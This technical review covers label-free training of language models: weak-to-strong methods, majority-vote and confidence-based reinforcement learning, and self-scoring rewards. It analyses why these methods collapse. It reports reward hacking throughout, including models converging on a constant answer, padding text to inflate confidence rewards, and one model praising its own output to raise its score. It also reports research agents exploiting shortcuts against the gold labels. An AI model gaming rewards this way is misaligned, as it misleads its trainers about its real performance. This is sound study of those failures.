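Canavan and colleagues tested only one 2024 model, Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter version in most tests and the 70-billion-parameter version in the test with political opinions. The model had to judge each claim without first writing out any reasoning. They also concede that some of the datasets are artificial. School math and gun rights are so different that combining them probably encouraged some methods to sort claims by subject, which might happen less with a more natural mixture.

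These tests did not include fine-tuning either, which could matter a good deal. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) discusses an earlier hypothesis that fine-tuning a strong model on a weaker model's labels makes concepts from pretraining more salient. If truth is one of those concepts, fine-tuning might succeed in cases where a probe picks out politics instead.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a half-billion-parameter model. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on gold labels each method closed. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers closed 23% of the gap after a week of tuning existing methods, while the agents' best method closed 97%.

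Another of the agents' methods, which closed 93% of the gap, combined CCS with the weak labels. It used the weak labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true", then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agreed. After fine-tuning the model on these weighted examples, it adjusted the model further so that its preferences were confident and reversed when the two responses swapped places.

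These numbers are impressive, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how each method scored against gold labels. Gold labels therefore influenced the choice of method, even though they were not used in training. The team had removed some obvious shortcuts, for example by balancing true and false labels at every level of difficulty in the coding data, but the agents found others. One agent worked out which language model had written each piece of code and which models' code was more often correct.

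Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method closed 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding. The second-best closed 75% on math but made coding performance worse. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, this was because the base model's own preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels.

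## Rewarding the majority answer and how models exploit it

Shrivastava and colleagues prevented collapse in some of their label-free runs by fixing the labels before training began. Reinforcement learning on majority votes usually generates new labels at every step. The model answers each question many times, its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the update changes the model that will produce the next label.

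### One training step

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Take 16 math problems and have the current model write 32 rollouts for each.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout, ignoring rollouts that don't contain a readable one.
3. Treat the most common answer to each problem as its pseudo-label.
4. Give each rollout a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
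5. Update the model with ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning, then start again with new problems.

The "majority" answer only has to be the most common one, so it can win with far less than half the votes.

Voting works at first because a model's most common answer is often better than its average answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a yes/no question. If its rollouts are independent, the majority of nine is right 73% of the time. Math problems have many possible answers, which helps further because mistakes are spread across different answers while correct solutions agree. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Individual answers were right 12.9% of the time, while majority answers were right on 37% of the problems.

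Voting makes things worse when the model favors a wrong answer. If it is right only 40% of the time on a yes/no question, the majority of nine is right just 27% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from bad luck in sampling. For a yes/no question that the model gets right with probability $\rho$, they show that the chance of $m$ rollouts picking a different answer from the model's true favorite is at most

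$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

This shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, so with more rollouts the vote is more likely to pick the model's most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, more rollouts make a wrong label more likely.

### Rewards for agreeing and penalties for dissenting

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the variant that divides each rollout's weight (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the rollout's advantage.

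Let $v$ be the share of rollouts that give the majority answer. These supporters earn 1 and the dissenters earn 0, so the average reward is $v$ and the variance is

$$v(1-v)^2 + (1-v)(0-v)^2 = v(1-v)$$

The advantages are therefore

$$A_{\text{supporter}} = \frac{1-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{dissenter}} = \frac{0-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

For a group of eight rollouts, this gives:

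| Rollouts with the majority answer | Advantage of each supporter | Advantage of each dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | no dissenters |

The penalty for each dissenter grows as the group approaches agreement. When agreement is complete, the problem no longer affects the model.

Training on gold labels uses the same formulas, with $v$ as the share of correct rollouts. If one rollout in eight is right and the other seven agree on a wrong answer, the right one gets an advantage of +2.65 with gold labels but −2.65 with majority voting. Majority voting then makes the wrong answer more common and more likely to win the next vote, a cycle that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes.

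In *JURY-RL*, which adds a formal proof check to the vote, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) derive these advantages and argue that the growing penalty drives out variety. They describe the penalty as growing without limit as $v$ approaches 1, but in a group of $G$ rollouts it is largest for a lone dissenter, whose advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or about −5.6 when $G$ is 32. The steep penalty also isn't necessary for collapse, because Shafayat and colleagues' models collapsed without it. Their method subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lone dissenter's advantage is −1.

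### The early gains

Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without the answers. It samples 64 rollouts per question for the majority vote and trains on 32 of them. The table gives average accuracy before and after training on each benchmark separately. AMC and MATH-500 contain math questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

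| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The math gains are large, and they exceed what the model would gain by always giving its original majority answer. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its majority vote before training. This is possible because the votes improve along with the model. Wrong votes can sometimes help too, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation. On MATH-500, TTRL with the 7-billion-parameter model came close to training on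 the gold labels for the same questions. Training that model on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so it wasn't just memorising answers.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics, though. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 32.5% of the second-hardest group. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words), against a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its accuracy was 71.2% and its responses averaged 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easier problems probably has trouble finishing or presenting its answers, and rewarding the majority answer could fix that without improving its reasoning. On the hardest group, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

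Shafayat and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems it had not trained on. The three training sets were about 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 mostly competition problems from the DAPO collection. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, whichever set it trained on. With MATH and the past AIME problems, the peak was about as high as with gold labels. With DAPO, the model reached about 75% of the accuracy that gold labels eventually produced.

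### What happened under longer training

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on gold labels kept improving the model. Training for more than two passes through MATH also led to a collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

The majority-vote reward and the divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of the original model both jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every DAPO problem with a few incoherent tokens and a final answer of 1. One problem was to count the perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The original model had begun a sensible solution that would lead to 8, but the trained model wrote "espionage", a dash and the answer 1.

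No such collapse occurred when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on AIME 2024 alone. They suggest that with only 30 problems, the model soon settles on an answer to each one and the training signal disappears. This may also explain why training was stable for Zuo and colleagues, whose benchmarks contain at most 500 questions. Ding's theory leads to a similar prediction. As *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) summarises it, the model settles each problem more slowly when there are more of them. A shift that affects all the answers grows at the same rate however many problems there are, so with enough problems it outpaces the settling.

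The number of problems can't be the only factor, because the model did not collapse in ten passes through the 919 past AIME problems. Difficulty seems to matter too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it did not collapse in three passes, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with gold labels. They could choose the easy problems without gold labels by picking those where the original model's majority was largest. They caution that longer training might still cause a collapse.

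Two other remedies worked. One was to stop training at the peak, which required gold labels for 1% of DAPO. The other was to have the original model vote once on every problem and use those pseudo-labels throughout training. Training was then stable and about as effective as with fresh votes. Fixed labels remove the incentive to give the same answer everywhere, since always answering 1 earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. However, the original model's wrong majority answers stay in the training data.

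### Correct reasoning followed by 0

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that Qwen2.5-3B, trained by majority vote on science problems, improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps, giving 0 as its answer to chemistry and physics problems. This would be harder to catch from the model's reasoning than the DAPO collapse, where a person would easily notice the incoherent text.

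At step 846, the model correctly multiplied 0.2 moles of sucrose by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams. In the wheel problem from the same step, it correctly divided the torque on the wheel by the friction constant. It still gave 0 as its final answer to both problems, and it earned the full reward because all the rollouts agreed on 0.

Majority voting scores only the final answer, so the reward is the same whether the reasoning before it stays sound, as it does here, or becomes nonsense, as it does on DAPO.

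The same experiments compared several models on math and science, using 1,024 training problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose pretraining included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved steadily under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at math while its reward rose. Zuo and colleagues had raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 43.9% to 61.6%. The most likely reason for the difference is that they trained and tested it on the same 500 questions, while the later experiments used a larger training set and separate tests.

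*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* links success to "reasoning faithfulness", meaning how well a model's reasoning supports its final answer. To test this, the researchers prepared Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before majority-vote training. Fine-tuning it on 43,500 solutions that included the full reasoning made its reasoning more faithful and allowed it to improve under majority voting, but fine-tuning it on only the final solutions to the same problems did not. The best results came from pretraining the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics before fine-tuning it on the full reasoning.

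This preparation depended on gold labels, because the researchers kept only worked solutions with correct final answers. They also used gold labels to choose the reinforcement-learning problems, keeping those the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. Majority voting therefore worked best after the researchers had used gold labels to prepare the model and choose the problems.

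### Why a constant answer is a best response

The average reward in a group equals $v$, the share of rollouts that give the most common answer. A model that answers 0 to every problem therefore gets an average reward of 1, while a model that is right 80% of the time on every problem, with its mistakes spread across different answers, gets about 0.8.

A single rollout also can't increase its reward by answering correctly. If the other 31 rollouts answer 0, a correct answer of 68.4 gets no reward, while another 0 gets the full reward. Answering 0 is therefore a best response in game-theoretic terms, meaning that no other answer would get a higher reward given the other rollouts' answers.

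A model that is always right also earns a reward of 1, as does one that gives any other fixed answer to each problem. But always answering 0 is easier to learn than always being right, because the model can ignore the problems. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this is why harder datasets cause earlier collapses.

Most of these methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which ought to discourage such drastic changes. In the DAPO experiments, the penalty was 0.001 times the divergence. Raising the vote share from 0.8 to 1 would therefore offset the penalty for a divergence of up to 200. A larger penalty would offer more protection but also slow useful learning.

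### Rewording the question

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the two-view method from image training. Its approach, originally called Co-Reward, has the model answer a math problem and a reworded version of it. The majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other, so an answer that depends on the wording is less likely to earn a reward.

A constant answer still passes this test, as MedGemma's "Yes" did. If the model always answers 0, both majorities are 0 and every rollout gets the full reward. Zhang and colleagues say only that their method makes trivial solutions harder to reach. Chen and colleagues think it usually delays reward hacking rather than prevents it, because a shortcut can eventually spread to every version of the question.

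A second version of Co-rewarding takes its pseudo-labels from a teacher whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the model's own, much like the target network in BYOL. This prevents the model's current answers from immediately determining its labels. But if the model keeps answering 0 for long enough, the teacher will eventually answer 0 too.

Delaying collapse can still help if training stops before it happens. Zhang and colleagues report stable training, and with Qwen3-8B-Base, rewording the questions gave 93.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 89.8% for plain majority voting and 87.3% for gold labels. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on nine benchmarks and found less favorable results. Rewording raised the average from 32.6% to 34.7% with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but was slightly worse than plain voting with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B.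 For methods that collapsed late in training, these figures are from the best point before the collapse, which Ye and colleagues chose using a labeled validation set.

### Newer collapses and repairs

In 2026, Ye and colleagues saw the same early gains and later collapse when training on 7,500 MATH problems. The number of distinct final answers in each batch dropped rapidly as accuracy fell. Eventually the model gave the same answer to every problem in a batch, and then across different batches. An operator could track the number of distinct answers without gold labels, since varied problems should rarely all have the same answer.

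They think the cause is that each update directly raises the probability of the tokens in the majority answer. If 0 is the majority answer on some problems, the model becomes more likely to answer 0 on any problem. The sucrose and wheel examples fit this explanation well, because the reasoning stayed intact and only the answer changed. The incoherent text in the DAPO collapse fits less well, because the reasoning disappeared too.

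Their fix excludes the answer tokens from the update, so training changes only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. It also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the votes. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average over the nine benchmarks was 43.3%, compared with 41.4% for majority voting and 43.9% for gold labels, and training remained stable. However, a constant answer would still earn the maximum reward, and the model could learn to give one because the update can still reinforce reasoning that always ends in 0.

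Wang and colleagues instead make more cautious updates on problems where the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons. They acknowledge that it can't detect when a decisive majority is wrong. A model that always answered 0 would have a unanimous vote on every problem, so its labels would look perfectly reliable by this measure.

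## Why rewards from a model's own confidence strengthen its first guesses

Majority voting measures a model's confidence indirectly, by counting answers. A developer can instead compute a reward directly from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. This reward also works for tasks such as essays, which have no short answer to vote on.

### Entropy minimisation

The idea is older than language models. According to He and colleagues, it goes back to low-density separation, the principle that a classifier should place the boundary between two classes where there are few examples. Grandvalet and Bengio put this into practice in 2004 with entropy minimisation. TENT, a 2020 method, uses the same idea to adapt image classifiers during testing, when there are no labels.

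Suppose photographs of cats and dogs form two clusters in a classifier's representation, with a gap between them. If the decision boundary cuts through a cluster, many photographs get probabilities near 0.5. Moving the boundary into the gap lowers the average entropy and also separates the cats from the dogs. But if the photographs cluster by whether they were taken indoors or outdoors, minimizing entropy moves the boundary into the gap between those clusters instead.

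For a single yes/no prediction, write the probability of "yes" as $p = \sigma(z)$ and measure entropy with natural logarithms. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore makes a positive $z$ larger and a negative $z$ more negative. A prediction of 0.6 rises towards 1, one of 0.4 falls towards 0, and one of 0.5 doesn't change. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the method relies on confident predictions tending to be right. It can still correct some mistakes, because all the examples share the classifier's parameters. Training on examples with confident predictions can shift the decision boundary enough to change the prediction for an uncertain one.

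### Four ways to reward confidence

A language model makes a prediction at every token. For a rollout of $n$ tokens, let $\pi_t$ be the model's probability distribution over the possible next tokens at position $t$, let $y_t$ be the token it picks there, and let $U$ be the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. He and colleagues compare these rewards:

| Reward | Formula |
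|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ |

Trajectory-level entropy, despite its name, is the average log-probability of the tokens the model generated. Token-level entropy depends on the whole distribution at each position, including tokens the model did not generate. Sequence probability is the chance of producing exactly a given rollout.

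Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from uniform. It depends more on how little probability the unlikely tokens get than on whether one token stands out. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. A model that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each has a self-certainty of about 2.1. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens, leaving 0.001% for each of the others, has a self-certainty of about 4.7, even though the first model is more confident by token-level entropy.

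### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards lead to sharpening, which moves probability towards the answers a model already preferred. Their theorem covers majority voting. It starts from a standard training goal that weighs the reward $r$ against the cost of moving away from a reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; E[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

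A larger $\beta$ makes moving away more expensive. For a fixed reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so this multiplies the probability of every rollout with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer starts with a share $p$ of the probability, its new share is

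$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the model gives its favorite answer 40% of the time. Training raises that share to $0.4 \times 2.718 / (0.4 \times 2.718 + 0.6)$, or 64%. If the updated model becomes the reference for each new round, the share rises to 83% after the second round and 93% after the third. The calculation is the same whether the favorite answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the right answer began at 30%, three rounds cut the right answer's share to about 3.5%.

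The theorem states that the share converges to 1, with the remainder eventually shrinking by a roughly constant factor each round. It assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update moves the model at least some minimum fraction of the way to that round's best policy. The result is hardly surprising under these assumptions, and the theorem is useful mainly for showing that correctness plays no part in the process.

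The 40% example also depends on replacing the reference model after each round. If the penalty were always measured against the original model and the same answer kept winning, the best policy would stay at 64% however long training lasted. A fixed reference could therefore limit sharpening, but only with a heavy penalty. At the weight of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used in their DAPO experiments, the multiplier is $e^{1000}$, and the default setup of He and colleagues has no penalty.

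To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four math problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The leading answers' shares rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps, and the leading answer never changed on any problem.

Ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts, often eight, so a stable majority is less certain. On the problem where the leading answer began at 6.6%, a group of eight independent rollouts would include that answer only about 42% of the time, so most of the early votes would have rewarded a different answer.

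The assumption of a stable majority also fails in the most extreme collapses. When a model switches to answering 0 or 1 on every problem, the majority answer changes on nearly all of them. The theorem treats each problem separately, so it explains how a model becomes surer of a mistake but not why it would replace its first guesses with a constant answer. Ding's explanation, in which the problems share parameters, accounts for this switch better.

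### Extending the theorem to the other rewards

He and colleagues extend the argument to the other confidence rewards in a proof sketch, which leaves out self-certainty. The sketch requires more probable rollouts to earn higher rewards, so that training makes them more probable still. With trajectory-level entropy, and the current model as the reference, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi(y)^{\,1 + 1/(\beta n)}$$

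If one rollout is twice as likely as another of the same length, and $\beta n = 1$, it becomes four times as likely after one round and sixteen times as likely after two.

If the reward is based on low token-level entropy, a less probable rollout can score higher. For example, a model might begin a two-token rollout with A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Two continuations are equally likely after A, but only one is possible after B. Each rollout that begins with A has a probability of 0.45 and an average entropy of 0.73 bits per token. The rollout that begins with B has a probability of only 0.1, but its average entropy is 0.23 bits per token, so it gets the higher reward. Training on this reward can therefore favor an unlikely opening that leads into predictable text over the model's first guess.

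### Early gains and later decline

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. For a while, the model trained on majority votes matched or beat the one trained on gold labels on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy declined while its majority-vote reward kept rising.

They tried to fix the problem by varying four settings for each of five rewards, the four in the table and majority voting. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the rollouts are, made some difference. Low temperatures made the pseudo-labels unstable, and a high one delayed the decline but lowered the peak. Batch size mattered more. Updating on very small batches caused a collapse within 20 steps, because later updates in a round relied on rewards assigned before the model changed. Even with the most stable combination of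 settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable and that tuning only changes when it happens. Their tuning experiments support this for one small model on one large dataset. The conclusion is harder to extend to every case because some of Shafayat et al.'s runs on other datasets did not collapse, though they might have with longer training.

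Only three of the 25 runs on single problems, which used the trajectory-level reward with eight rollouts per step, ended with a change in correctness. He and colleagues judged correctness by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and can give a different answer from the highest-reward rollout. In the two runs that went from wrong to right, the highest-reward rollout was usually right. In the run that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong answers. So the reward can correct a model's first answer when its most confident complete solution is better than its greedy one.

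### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

Each of the five rewards compared failed in a way that its formula helps to explain. Training on sequence probability produced very short answers. Each extra token lowers this reward by multiplying it by a number below 1. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has a reward of about 0.000027. Raising the probability of every token in the long answer to 0.95 would multiply its reward by about 220, but cutting the answer to 10 tokens would multiply it by about 13,000.

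The policy-gradient update makes this worse. If one rollout in a group of eight is much shorter than the others, its reward is so much larger that the other rewards are effectively zero by comparison. GRPO then gives the short rollout an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, whether or not any of them solves the problem.

Both entropy-based rewards produced repetitive text instead. They average over tokens, so adding predictable text to a response can raise its reward. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model then repeats an easily predicted phrase for another 900 tokens, at an average of −0.01 per token, the average for the whole response rises to −0.059. The reward is now more than eight times closer to its maximum of zero, although the solution hasn't changed. The experiments allowed responses of up to 7,168 tokens, which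 left plenty of room for such padding.

He and colleagues suggest that the sequence-probability reward would probably stop favoring short answers if it used the average log-probability. But that average is the trajectory-level reward they also tested, which led to repetition, so dividing by length seems to replace one exploit with another.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. A majority vote counts only final answers, so it creates no direct incentive to shorten or pad the reasoning. To explain self-certainty's slower decline, He and colleagues point to its comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider less aggressive than maximizing probability directly. The four-token example is consistent with this, since a model can score well on self-certainty while keeping two continuations open. But self-certainty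 is an average over tokens, so the formula doesn't rule out padding with predictable text if training goes on for longer.

An operator without gold labels could still notice very short or repetitive responses by tracking response length and reading a few responses. A slow decline in accuracy would be much harder to spot if the responses still looked normal.

### Why small training sets avoid collapse

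He and colleagues also trained the same model by majority vote on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The model went through the smallest set 600 times and the largest just over once. Training was stable only on the small sets, so repeating the same problems can't be what causes the collapse.

Their explanation is that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behavior. As evidence, they measured how far the trained model's output distribution had moved from the original model's on the training problems. After 600 steps, the divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The increase fits the explanation, but a doubling seems too small to account for the difference between a stable model and a collapsed one.

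A simpler factor may also contribute. With 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed on nearly every answer, so training largely stopped before the model could drift. Shafayat and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for their own small run. The two explanations could both be true, and the experiment doesn't test them separately.

Small training sets suit test-time training because a test usually has few questions. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then stayed stable, both on those questions and on AIME 2024. They call this a safe application. It is safe in that general accuracy holds up, even in a run where nearly all of the majority answers were wrong. But someone who needed the answers to the questions in that run would still get wrong ones, and the model would be more confident in them.

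### Collapse as a measure of the starting model

Some models withstand this training much longer than others. On DAPO, the agreement between majority-vote rewards and gold-label rewards fell nearly to zero within 200 steps for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 steps, while a fine-tuned version improved for a time before it collapsed. The two base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts. He et al. therefore doubt that entropy alone determines how well a model can learn from its own rewards. They think what matters is whether the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness.

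One proposed measure of this is the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority voting. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the gold label. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, every rollout gets 1 from the vote but would get 0 from the gold label, so reward accuracy is zero.

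The Model Collapse Step is meant to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels. He and colleagues tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, and those that collapsed later gained more from gold labels. The measure predicted the gains at least as well as a standard one based on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@k is easy to inflate on multiple-choice questions, since a model that guesses often enough will eventually pick the right option.

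The experiments saved computation by using settings that make models collapse quickly. The seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Measuring these collapse points took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with gold labels. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable under different settings. However, the seven results fall into two widely separated groups, so a strong correlation might mostly reflect the difference between the groups. Establishing how well the measure distinguishes between two fairly similar models would require testing more models.

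Another problem is that the formula for reward accuracy compares each rollout's reward with the gold-label reward, even though He and colleagues list needing no gold labels as one of the measure's advantages. A label-free version would need a different sign of collapse, such as the sudden drop in the number of distinct final answers that Ye and colleagues observed. That might work well for models that collapse to the same answer for every problem, but it could miss a model that settles on a different wrong answer for each one.

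### Models that score their own answers

A developer can also ask the model directly how good its answer is. This score can cover qualities that token probabilities don't measure, such as whether an answer is kind or well organised. But the model can then raise its reward either by writing better answers or by writing answers that are no better but that it rates more highly.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) tried this with Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model. The 2,400 training prompts were mostly about the model itself, including questions about its feelings and risks from AI, along with some moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model for a score from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used it as the answer's reward. The scoring reply earned a reward only for containing a valid number, so training did not directly encourage higher scores. Zhong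 asked for a grade for the response in half of the 60 runs, and in the other half told the model that it was in training and could use the score to shape itself.

All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. At least one learned to describe its own answer as complete, well structured and worth a "full Band 10/10". This is reward hacking, because the model then scored the text that contained the praise.

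These outcomes may have differed because a model can lack a stable initial preference among answers to open questions about its nature. The sharpening theorem assumes such a preference when it predicts that the model's initially preferred answer will become dominant, so the different outcomes may not contradict it. Without a stable preference, small accidents of sampling could decide which kind of answer becomes more common, and GRPO would amplify them. If fifteen of sixteen answers get a 9 and one gets an 8, the answer with the 8 has an advantage of about −3.9, even if the difference in score was arbitrary. Zhong did not test this explanation.

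Even before training, the scores were not very informative. When prompted to grade 248 of its answers, the model gave a single number only 71 times, and 42 of those were 9s. The constant solution also appeared again, with many of the trained models answering "Yes" to almost any question. Such a model will also answer "Yes" when asked whether it is conscious, so Zhong also plotted the results without the models that answered "Yes" excessively. Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project and notes that it did not test most of the design choices separately. Still, it shows that self-scoring can change one model in many different ways, with no outside evidence to favor any of them.

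Larger models may give more sensible scores, but they can also be biased towards their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* describes models that rate their own text more highly than text by people or other models, relative to human annotators' judgments. Fine-tuning a model to be better or worse at recognising its own text strengthened or weakened this preference accordingly, which suggests that recognition causes it. In reinforcement learning, subtracting the group's average reward would cancel a bonus that every rollout received equally, but the rollouts most characteristic of the model would keep any extra bonus, which would push the model further towards its existing habits.

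One response is to let other models give the rewards. In *Co-RL* (Li, 2026), several models that share no parameters train at the same time, and each gets its rewards from its peers. Using models of different families and sizes, and giving them differently worded problems, makes their errors less alike. Li reports average gains of 3.0–8.6% across seven text benchmarks and less tendency to collapse. A model would still earn a reward for a mistake that its peers share.

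## When wrong majority answers still improve a model

Training a model on its own majority votes can correct some of its wrong majority answers, even though each vote only returns the answer the model already prefers. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on MATH-500, the share of problems with a correct majority answer rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The sharpening theorem can't explain this rise because it assumes that the majority answer to each problem stays the same throughout training.

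He et al. saw similar improvements in two experiments where most of the rewarded answers were wrong. In the first, they picked six problems on which a small model's most confident rollout was usually wrong. They trained the model on each problem separately, rewarding confidence instead of votes, and tested it on two other problems it had been getting wrong. After training, it answered both correctly.

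However, the two test problems were unusually easy to fix. They were the two that had gone from wrong to right in the single-problem runs, so the model may have needed only a small push towards its most confident rollouts, regardless of which problem it trained on.

For the second experiment, He and colleagues selected 32 problems from the DAPO collection on which the model's majority answer over 64 rollouts was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training then took a new majority vote among eight rollouts at each step. One or two of these votes were right in a few early steps, and none were after 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. They suggest that models memorise a few answers when the training set is small, but that alone would have left accuracy on other problems unchanged.

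### One update from many problems

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang argue that considering one problem at a time is misleading. Each problem contributes a gradient, the direction of parameter change that would most increase the reward on that problem. Training adds the gradients from a batch and then updates the shared parameters once.

In batches of 64 to 128 problems, each problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. The full majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of these, almost entirely because of the other problems in the batch.

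A wrong pseudo-label can also give most rollouts the correct reward. Suppose six of 32 rollouts give a wrong majority answer, two give the right answer, and the other 24 give various other wrong answers. Those 24 correctly get zero reward, so three quarters of the rewards match what the gold label would have given. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a case from TTRL in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

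### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

When the majority answer is right, voting and gold labels give identical rewards. The two updates therefore differ only because of problems with wrong majorities. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ measures shrinkage, the share of the gold update that voting fails to deliver. The vector $E_\perp$ is misdirection, and $R_\perp$ is its length divided by the length of the gold update. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

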